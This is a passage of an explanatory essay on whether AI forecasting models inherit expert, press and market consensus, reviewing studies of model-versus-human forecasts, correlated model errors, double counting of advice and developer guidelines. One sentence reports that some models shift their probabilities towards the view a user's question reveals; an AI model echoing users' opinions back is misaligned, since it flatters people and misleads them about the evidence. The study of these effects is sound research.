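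Good Judgment also asks whether the best systems forecast independently or only process market prices. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. For example, they stayed at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut while traders were in the low 90s. The test is narrow, and Good Judgment is a company describing its own forecasters' success.

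Dominus' figures offer some evidence that Cassi does more than copy the market price. On market questions, Cassi and the superforecasters were the only two entries whose lead over the price looked convincing when tested individually, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, which makes the individual tests more reasonable, but neither result remained significant after correcting for testing all 527 entries. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right, so people also use the market as a starting point.

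Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters it selects in its FutureEval tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when Metaculus gave a confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The professionals still did better individually, taking the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten.

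De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition that summer, as of late August. He works with a company that enters such systems. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

Near-parity in FutureEval would be strong evidence against copying if the bots had no crowd forecast to copy, but that has not been established. Even if Metaculus hid its own crowd forecast, bots that search the web could have found a market price for a similar question elsewhere. To rule that out, the organisers would have to block market sites, as Alur and colleagues did, or use questions that no market or crowd had yet answered.

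## Contested questions and cases where the consensus was wrong

Settled science is a poor test of inheritance because consensus and evidence agree there. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) used five topics on which experts largely agree: cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. These suited its aim of testing whether language models vote on policy proposals as experts would. Questions that divide experts, or on which most experts turned out to be wrong, are more useful for studying inheritance.

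### What a model could reproduce when experts disagree

When experts disagree, a model might reproduce the spread of their opinions, the average, or the version that appears in the press. For example, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked experts how likely it was that COVID-19 came from a natural spillover from animals, a research-related accident or another cause. Their average answers were 77%, 21% and 2%, Medical Brief reports. About a quarter were very sure of a natural origin, so many of the others must have put it well below 77%. Half also thought major gaps in the research remained.

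In March 2024, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) reported that superforecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 74%. According to Fortune (2025), the CIA judged in January 2025 that a laboratory leak was the most plausible explanation, but with low confidence.

A model that had inherited the experts' average would give a natural origin a probability of about 77% every time. If models reproduced the spread of the experts' estimates, their answers would range from near-certainty to serious doubt. If they reflected press coverage, models trained on text from after January 2025 might give an accident a higher probability, even if the first-hand evidence had not changed.

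No published study appears to have put the survey's question to language models. The closest is a demonstration by the AI company Opper, in which six models all concluded that COVID-19 was not created in a lab. An expert who gives a research accident a 21% probability could reach the same conclusion, because 21% is less than half and because a natural virus can also escape from a lab. We therefore can't infer from the models' agreement whether their probabilities match the experts' average.

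### Economists' panels

Economics has much better data, because the Clark Center has polled panels of prominent academic economists on policy statements since 2011. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these statements to 15 models and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. Each model chose one of five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

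The models did not reproduce the economists' spread of opinion. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the one-third of questions that most divided the economists, two models agreed 61.0% of the time and two economists 31.2%. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same developer.

Some of this agreement comes from the way models use the scale. They chose "strongly agree" in 0.1% of cases and "agree" in 60%, while economists who gave an opinion chose these options about 16% and 41% of the time. If answers were drawn at random from each group's overall distribution, two models would agree 44% of the time and two economists 28%. The models' narrower range of answers could explain about half of the gap. The rest arises because models tend to answer particular questions alike.

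The models agreed with one another more often than with the panel of economists. They gave the panel's most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, while the economists themselves gave it 52% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models gave that answer more often than the typical economist did. The models' shared views may come from textbooks, the press or similar post-training. Gürdal and Torul did not measure press opinion, so their data can't separate these sources.

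Models may agree more often with prominent economists. On the same question, a typical model was 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points more likely to match a Nobel laureate than another economist, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 models. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training text gives too much weight to famous economists. That would fit the echo explanation, but the effect is small, and laureates may also have better judgment. The models also matched American panelists more often than European ones.

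Gürdal and Torul put most weight on another result, that models did worse where economists were divided. The models also seemed to do worse on recent questions, but most of that trend disappeared after adjusting for how much the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text.

This conclusion goes further than the data, because the study counts an answer as correct if it was the panel's most common one. If 40% of the economists choose "agree" and 35% choose "uncertain", the most common answer is close to arbitrary, and a competent economist reasoning carefully would often miss it too. Scores on such questions would be lower both for a model that needs a consensus to copy and for one that reasons independently. For the same reason, it means little that 13 models' confidence matched their accuracy better than the economists' did.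 The models were better calibrated about what the panel would say, which may differ from what is true.

Comparing polls from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff gives a cleaner test. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average distance from the panel's most common answer jumped by 0.21 points on the five-point scale just after the cutoff (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku showed no such jump. The panels' votes are public, so Gemini may have learned some of them or the commentary around them. Both models are old and their results differ, but the method would work on newer models as polls accumulate.

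A model that recognised that experts were divided should at least be less sure of its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated clearly lower confidence on divisive questions, while Grok 4.1's stated confidence hardly changed. On average, the models rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

### The average without the spread

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, tested how well a model can reconstruct opinions that were never public. They had GPT-5.4 play the CFO of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 real answers to a confidential survey from 2002 to 2025. The model averaged 56.6 and the executives averaged 60.1.

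The spread of the model's ratings depended on whether the prompt included an executive's earlier answers. When it did, the ratings in a given quarter varied 90% as much as the real ones. For executives answering for the first time, they varied only 26% as much, even though the model had their companies, industries and locations and could search the web.

This kind of role-play measures ĉ, the model's report of a consensus, not the model's own credence. The result still matters for deference because a forecast of 60 that everyone agrees on deserves more trust than one that averages very different views. A model that underestimates disagreement can't distinguish the two.

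In an earlier study, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) had a GPT model read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021 and turned its answers into a monthly series of economic expectations. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023), the series closely matched existing surveys, including their errors. For example, the model reacted too little to new information, as the consensus of professional forecasters often does.

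A shared error supports inheritance more strongly than a shared correct answer does, because a model is less likely to reach an error from the evidence alone. But Bybee's model had the articles in its prompt, and financial journalists constantly quote forecasters, so the model could have picked up the forecasters' errors from the articles rather than from its training.

### Company earnings

Analysts' published forecasts of a company's earnings per share give researchers a dated consensus and a spread of opinion to compare with the outcome. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (October 2026), Wang, Ji and colleagues used these forecasts to test 13 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models read a company's quarterly report and forecast its earnings for the next quarter, either by giving a number directly or by choosing an adjustment to the analysts' mean forecast.

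Only 41.1% of the direct forecasts were within the range of the analysts' forecasts, while 35.0% were below every analyst's forecast and 23.9% were above every analyst's. Their average position was still close to the centre, at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts, because low and high forecasts offset each other in the average. The average therefore doesn't show how often the direct forecasts agreed with the analysts'.

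The result is also weak evidence of inheritance, because any pull towards the centre could have come from the prompt. Even for the direct forecasts, the prompt included the analysts' mean and median and an instruction to treat the consensus as an anchor.

Having the models start from the analysts' mean raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error by 10.8 in earnings per share. That increase is oddly large, because the models could adjust the mean by at most 3 in either direction. If they kept to that limit on the same set of reports, the analysts' mean must have been much further from the outcome, on average, than the direct forecasts were, presumably because of a few extreme cases. Anchoring changed typical forecasts much less. The share that beat the median analyst rose by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and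 the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. These results suggest that anchoring made the forecasts more like the analysts' without making them better.

Another part of the study separates consensus from evidence more clearly. The models scored each report on how they expected the share price to react, and Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of these scores with that of the actual returns. Adding the company's financial figures to the prompt improved the match slightly but reliably, while adding the analysts' expectations did not, which makes sense because share prices should already reflect them.

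To check that the models used the figures and did not just recognise the company, Wang and colleagues removed names and dates from the reports given to Qwen3-32B. Its scores had a rank correlation with returns of 0.072 when it saw the company's own figures and 0.049 when it saw another company's. These correlations are small, but the drop means the model was using the figures it was given.

Disagreement among models may not warn of disagreement among experts. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. Calls on which the models disagreed were not followed by significantly more disagreement among analysts, larger errors in the analysts' consensus or more turbulent trading.

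### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest recent case of a consensus that proved wrong. In the 2022 tournament mentioned earlier for its estimates of human extinction, 169 specialists and superforecasters also predicted how AI would do on four tests. Three are sets of questions for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (long texts). The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities the forecasters assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

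| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters used bad judgment. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen, and 2.3% may have been reasonable given the evidence in 2022.

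A run of errors in the same direction is evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are biased. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and six of them happen. If 10% was right each time, the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000, so the forecaster's probabilities were far more likely too low. Errors in both directions would not support that conclusion, because some unlikely events happen and some likely ones don't, even when every probability is right.

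The four AI results were related, since one period of rapid progress could raise all four scores. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the specialists' to about 1 in 500. In the extreme case where the Olympiad gold always came with the other three, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. Their actual probability for all four lies somewhere between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43, and there is no agreed way to say where, so it is unclear how strongly the results count against them.

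The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50.

The pattern continued in 2026. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, OpenAI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude.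 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the 17 million lines of formal proof with several checking programs.

The 5% was in line with what experts had said earlier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of 339 experts, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is

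1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6% a year.

Most of these experts therefore expected the event, but not so soon. An even spread is a poor assumption when a technology is improving quickly, and by the summer of 2026 forecasters had evidence of such improvement, including the Olympiad gold.

Whether forecasters consistently underestimate AI is still in dispute. Alexander writes that the best of them have done so every year, but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. A list of only missed forecasts will always show a consistent pattern, so a fair count must include forecasts that held. The Metaculus crowd gave a 1% chance to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa, deadline July 2025), and no AI solved one by then. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones in 2023 and judged them about right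 overall. The tournament is better evidence than a list of failures because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also says that AI specialists have predicted the field better than superforecasters have, which fits the table.

### Whether models made the same mistakes

These misses are evidence of inheritance only if models made similar forecasts before the outcomes were known. Alexander's 5% covers AI forecasters as well as human ones, so the leading systems apparently shared the low estimate. But these systems search the web, so they could have picked up the estimate from what people were saying there rather than from their training text.

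*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers an anecdote about a single model. In a chat, Claude gave a proof of the hypothesis a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus crowd expected a proof around 2035. If the daily chance were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% by then, the chance in any 40 days would be just under 1%. Claude's figure was almost 20 times lower, so it was not repeating the crowd. The figure may have come from a crude base rate. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and an event that happens once in 167 years has a 0.07% chance of falling in a given 40 days. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

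The aftermath is a better test. P versus NP, another Millennium Problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the market price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the new one is an overreaction. The Riemann proof was evidence about what AI can do, but it settled nothing about P versus NP itself. Researchers could ask the same question of models whose training text ends before and after that week. If the market price later falls, they could test whether a model trained on text from after the fall also gives a lower probability.

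### Where models did better than experts

A model that predicts research results better than the experts in a field can't merely be repeating the typical expert. For example, on one task in *EconCausal* (2025), a test of reasoning about economic cause and effect, commercial models answered 50.3% of the questions correctly and open models 39.0%, compared with 23.3% for economists.

The comparison is very small: three economists answered ten questions each and got seven of the 30 right. If their answers are treated as independent, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 12% to 41%, a range that includes the open models' score but not the commercial models'. The questions were not limited to the economists' own specialties, and a model that had read the underlying research would have had an advantage. Even if the models had won a fair comparison, the result would not show where their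 skill came from, because a model that combines many experts' views can beat each of them without independent judgment, as the work on denoising showed.

### Shared errors on Metaculus questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) directly compares models' forecasting errors with people's. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025 and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. The models answered in 2025, after many of the outcomes were known. To limit contamination, Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with near certainty.

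On the remaining 414 questions, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.212 to 0.248, compared with 0.100 for the crowd forecast (lower is better). So these models had not accurately absorbed the crowd's forecasts.

The three models' errors were strongly correlated, averaging 0.77 across the three pairs and 0.78 without the suspect questions. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect a single oracle with some noise. For comparison, he cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

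As with the Polymarket forecasts, shared outcomes inflate the correlation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two models produce random numbers that have nothing to do with the question or with each other, the correlation between their errors is

r = Var(o)/(Var(o) + Var(p)),

where Var(o) is the variance of the outcomes and Var(p) that of each model's forecasts. If a third of the questions resolve "yes", Var(o) is 0.22. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, Var(p) is 0.0625, and r is 0.78. Two random-number generators could thus produce the reported result. The real models were not random, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they held the same opinions. The crowd's errors on the same questions would have been a fairer benchmark than a figure from another study, and Spiro doesn't report how they correlate with the models'.

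He then asked whether people had begun to follow the models. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, he compared the last crowd forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. He fitted

change = β₀ + β₁(outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂(models' forecast − earlier forecast),

so that β₁ measures movement towards the truth and β₂ any further movement towards the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which means that the crowd moved 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between them. This was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

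Spiro points out that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The data are consistent with anything from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. The crowd moved only 0.6 points per 10 towards the truth, so it could have moved as far towards the models as towards the truth. The test also ends about two months after the launch and uses models that did not exist then, so it is weak evidence about forecasters who consult AI today.

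In the last part of the study, which bears most directly on inheritance, Spiro averaged the errors by topic, separately for the periods before and after ChatGPT's launch. A positive number in the table is how many percentage points too high the forecasts were on average.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
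| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's pattern of biases across topics closely resembled the models' (r = 0.87). People could not have learned these biases from the models, so Spiro infers that the models inherited them from human writing. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

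The inference rests on only five averages, and their correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The correlation also depends heavily on technology. Without that topic, it falls to about 0.55 over the other four averages, which does not support the inference. In economics and health, the models' estimates were too high by 8 and 12 points, while the crowd's were almost unbiased.

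The crowd and the models are scored on the same outcomes, which is a problem here too. The technology average for the earlier period comes from 16 questions. If such events happen a quarter of the time, the share that happens in a sample of 16 will typically vary by about 11 percentage points by chance. When unusually few happen, both the crowd and the models look too optimistic, wherever their forecasts came from.

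Spiro calls this analysis suggestive. It is compatible with inheritance, but people and models would also make similar errors if they relied on the same misleading evidence, such as companies' promises about launch dates. A stronger test would compare the forecasts on each of the 568 questions instead of using five averages, and would treat events that happened separately from events that did not. Spiro's original queries cost only $20 to $30.

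## Using a model as an adviser

A model that tracks the informed consensus is a useful adviser for most people on most questions, because their own guess is usually worse. Suppose events of some kind happen with probability q. A forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Nobody can avoid the first term, so only the distance between p and q matters. Suppose q is 30%, the consensus is 40%, and someone who hasn't followed the subject guesses 60%. The guess scores 0.30 on average and the consensus scores 0.22, where lower is better. That person gains by adopting the model's 40%, even though it is wrong, whether the model inherited the number or worked it out.

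*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 10 datasets of human decisions made with and without AI advice. In five of them, the same people judged the same cases both ways, for example whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. Advice improved the accuracy of weak, middling and strong performers. These tasks have definite answers, though, and the answers are not matters of public dispute.

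For forecasts, the gain is less certain. Harford reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that ordinary models score just over 61 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and ordinary people score 62.8. Answering 50% to every question scores 50. The figure for people probably overstates an individual's accuracy, because ForecastBench scores the median of the public's forecasts. Models are also more convenient. Astral Codex Ten describes paying $8 for a specialised AI system's forecast, which took five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

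### Counting the same news twice

How much a reader should learn from a model's answer depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a government will fall, and a week of news coverage moves the reader to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The reader then asks a model, which also gives 80% because it drew on the same coverage. If the reader treats this as independent evidence, the odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. A second model with the same answer, counted the same way, would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%. The reader should stay at 80%, because neither model has added any information about the government.

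For someone who starts at even odds and has not seen the news, the same answer is worth a great deal, and moving from 50% to 80% is correct. More generally, if a is the reader's probability, m the model's, and s the probability that their shared evidence would support by itself, the combined probability P is given by

logit P = logit a + logit m − logit s.

This assumes that both started at even odds and that the evidence they don't share is independent. Suppose the reader also has a friend in parliament, whose account doubles the reader's odds from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. The model has read polls that the reader missed, which triple its odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. The combined odds are 8 × 12/4 = 24 to 1, or 96%. Multiplying 8 by 12 without dividing by 4 would count the news twice and give 96 to 1, or 99%.

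In practice, readers don't know s. They could estimate it roughly if the model named its sources, so inheritance does more harm when the model gives a bare probability than when its answer begins "most newspapers think". Readers can double count even without inheritance, because a model that had weighed the coverage carefully would also give 80%, and multiplying the odds would be the same mistake. Inheritance adds a further error when the coverage counts one early report many times, since the 80% is then already too high.

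Botas and colleagues found that some models move towards the view that a question reveals. A reader who seems convinced may therefore get back a somewhat higher probability and take it as support, which counts their own opinion twice.

### How many opinions several models are worth

A careful reader might ask several models and trust the answer if they agree. How much this helps depends on the error correlation r between them. If N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of independent forecasters would:

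N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

For the three models in Spiro's study, r was 0.77, so together they count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more models hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/r. The table gives some examples, and its lowest correlation is in the range that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
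|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The figure of 1.2 measures how much averaging reduces the error. If three models each have a Brier score of 0.23 and their errors average out to zero, the average of their forecasts would score about 0.195. The figure doesn't show that the models make the same forecasts, because the unpredictable part of the outcomes, which is common to all forecasters' errors, could produce Spiro's correlation by itself.

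Agreement on a single question is just as hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Two specialised AI systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The two AI forecasts may not be independent, because such systems usually run on one of a few leading models, and Preseen may have read many of the 212 sources that FutureSearch cited. The superforecaster's estimate adds more information, unless she relied on the same sources.

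Questions with known answers avoid the problem of shared surprise. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a test focused on common misconceptions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B each received $100 of simulated money and traded on which of two answers was correct. Each copy saw the current price and bought an answer only if its stated confidence in that answer was above the price.

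The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did no better.

Begin and colleagues then asked whether post-training was responsible. They compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour whichever of two answers raters preferred. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. For ten copies of the larger model, the effective number fell from 1.9 to 1.3. The correlation rose even more in a pair of models from Princeton, but the one without preference training was barely better than chance.

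Preference training also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a user got better advice but had less to gain by asking again.

Begin and colleagues conclude that preference training causes a monoculture. Their evidence is convincing for copies of one model but weaker for models from different companies, because copies can become more correlated just by choosing their most likely answer more often. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time, its copies will often disagree. If that share rises to 99%, they rarely will, even though the most likely answer is the same. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 had a similar effect without any training, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85.

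Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.40 between families and 0.68 within them. At that level, three models from different families would count as 1.7 independent forecasters. Users with only one model can still get some variety by giving copies of it different roles, such as sceptic or specialist. With ten copies, this lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The questions focused on misconceptions, which probably raises all these correlations, since models trained on similar text would have learned the same popular errors. But those are also the questions on which a second opinion would be most valuable.

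### When answers return as evidence

Later readers and models can learn from a model's answers, because people post them online and training corpora already include text by other models. The size of the effect on probabilities is easier to model than to observe.

As an illustration, let cₜ be the consensus in the corpus of one generation of models, h the opinion people would reach without models, and a the weight of model-written text in the next corpus. The factor b is 1 if models repeat the consensus and more than 1 if they exaggerate it. Then

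logit cₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) logit h + a · b · logit cₜ.

Models that only repeat the consensus of their training text delay its correction but don't prevent it. Suppose the consensus was 20%, but new evidence has moved people to 60%. If model-written text gets half the weight in each new corpus, the consensus in the next three corpora is 38%, 49% and 55%.

Exaggeration is more dangerous. With b at 1.5 and a still at 0.5, the consensus settles at 69%, above the 60% that people would give without models. If a rises to 0.8, the product of a and b exceeds 1 and the old opinion reinforces itself. A consensus that began at 20% then drifts towards 0, although people without models would still say 60%. Nobody knows realistic values for a or b on contested questions. But under the earlier formula for post-training, a modest majority could become near-certainty, so values of b above 1 are at least plausible.

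Experiments have produced such runaway feedback in simulated groups. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 new computer-generated songs. For each model, one group of 1,440 simulated listeners judged the songs without seeing anyone else's choices, while sixteen groups of 720 could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of the sixteen groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

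All 13 models followed the crowd. In 12 of them, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent group did, even when the songs were in random order. With random order, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's had in a similar experiment. When popular songs came first, they moved about four times as far. Stronger models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

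The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to music while the models read lyrics. Songs are also a matter of taste, and the feedback came through the prompt rather than through training. The study is good evidence that models can amplify one another's choices, but it doesn't measure how much an answer posted today will shift a model trained next year.

There are few observations of how people respond to a model's advice. Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasters had begun to follow the models, but the result was inconclusive. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot suggesting that feedback between people and AI systems can amplify small biases more than feedback among people does.

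None of this measures the whole loop, in which a model's answer reaches the web and then affects a later model's probability. To detect the loop, researchers could look for an unusual number that an early model often gave and that no person had published. If models trained on later web text gave that number more often than models trained on the same text without the machine-written pages, they probably learned it from those pages.

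### How people respond to AI advice

The dangers described so far depend on people following what models tell them. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people mostly stuck to their first judgment whether or not the AI's advice was good. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

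This may protect people from an inherited error, but it also deprives them of most of the benefit. It may not apply to double counting, because the reader in that example already agrees with the model. The decisions were also choices between two options, such as cancer or no cancer, so they don't show how far someone at 60% would move on learning that a model's estimate is 80%.

Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure that keeps the judgments independent. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides the case. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability k, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right with probability

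hk + h²(1 − k) + (1 − h)kh.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 70% of the time (h) and the AI is right 77% of the time (k), the total is about 81%, which is higher than for one person or the AI alone.

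The researchers used more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people to calculate how the procedure would have done with every possible pair of people. It was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. The weakest performers gained most. But the procedure needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers recombined existing decisions, the result doesn't show how people would behave if they knew that someone else might settle the case.

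The advantage came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed. In a typical 100 cases, they disagreed in 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People with advice would get about 18 of the 34 right. The second person would get about 21 right, having chosen the AI's answer in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 47% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the independent procedure does better whenever the AI is right in more than 47% of disagreements.

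The 47% rejection rate means that when the AI was wrong, an independent second person made the same mistake more than half the time. This is a concern for contested questions because, if the press consensus is wrong, the model and both people may have learned the error from the same articles. The first person and the model would then agree, and nobody would consult the second person. Keeping judgments separate prevents people from copying the model, but doesn't remove errors they already share with it.

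Even so, a reader working alone can borrow the first step and write down an estimate, with reasons, before asking the model. The reader can then check whether the model's reasons are new. Another reason for this habit, from Harford, is that much of the value of a forecast lies in the thinking that produces it. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, an effect that reading a model's estimate presumably does not have.

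### What developers ask of their models

A Claude model that merely repeated official positions would fall short of Anthropic's stated aims. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, says Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to" and should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

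In the same text, Anthropic says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be "wary of actively promoting its own views". Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them all in one direction could make their views more alike. The concern about correlated errors therefore also applies to the people who take the advice.

Calibration and restraint can conflict when a user asks for a probability on a contested question. Claude can decline to share an opinion without being dishonest, but Anthropic condemns "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" given to avoid controversy, such as answering 50% to every political question. One way to satisfy both demands is to give the probability, the main reasons for it and the best case against it, so the user can evaluate it.

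OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can take a side on contested questions when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach them objectively. The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

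*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is about decisions over what people really want, not about disputed facts, but its instruction to bring up overlooked considerations and "help the user reflect" would also suit a forecast.

These documents set out what the companies want, but the models may do something else. Constantin notes that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Such rules are hard to apply to inherited probabilities, because a model can break them without any sign of doing so. For example, Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its answer. A model that cannot trace an inherited number could do its best to follow this rule and still leave out the source.

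### Remedies and the evidence for them

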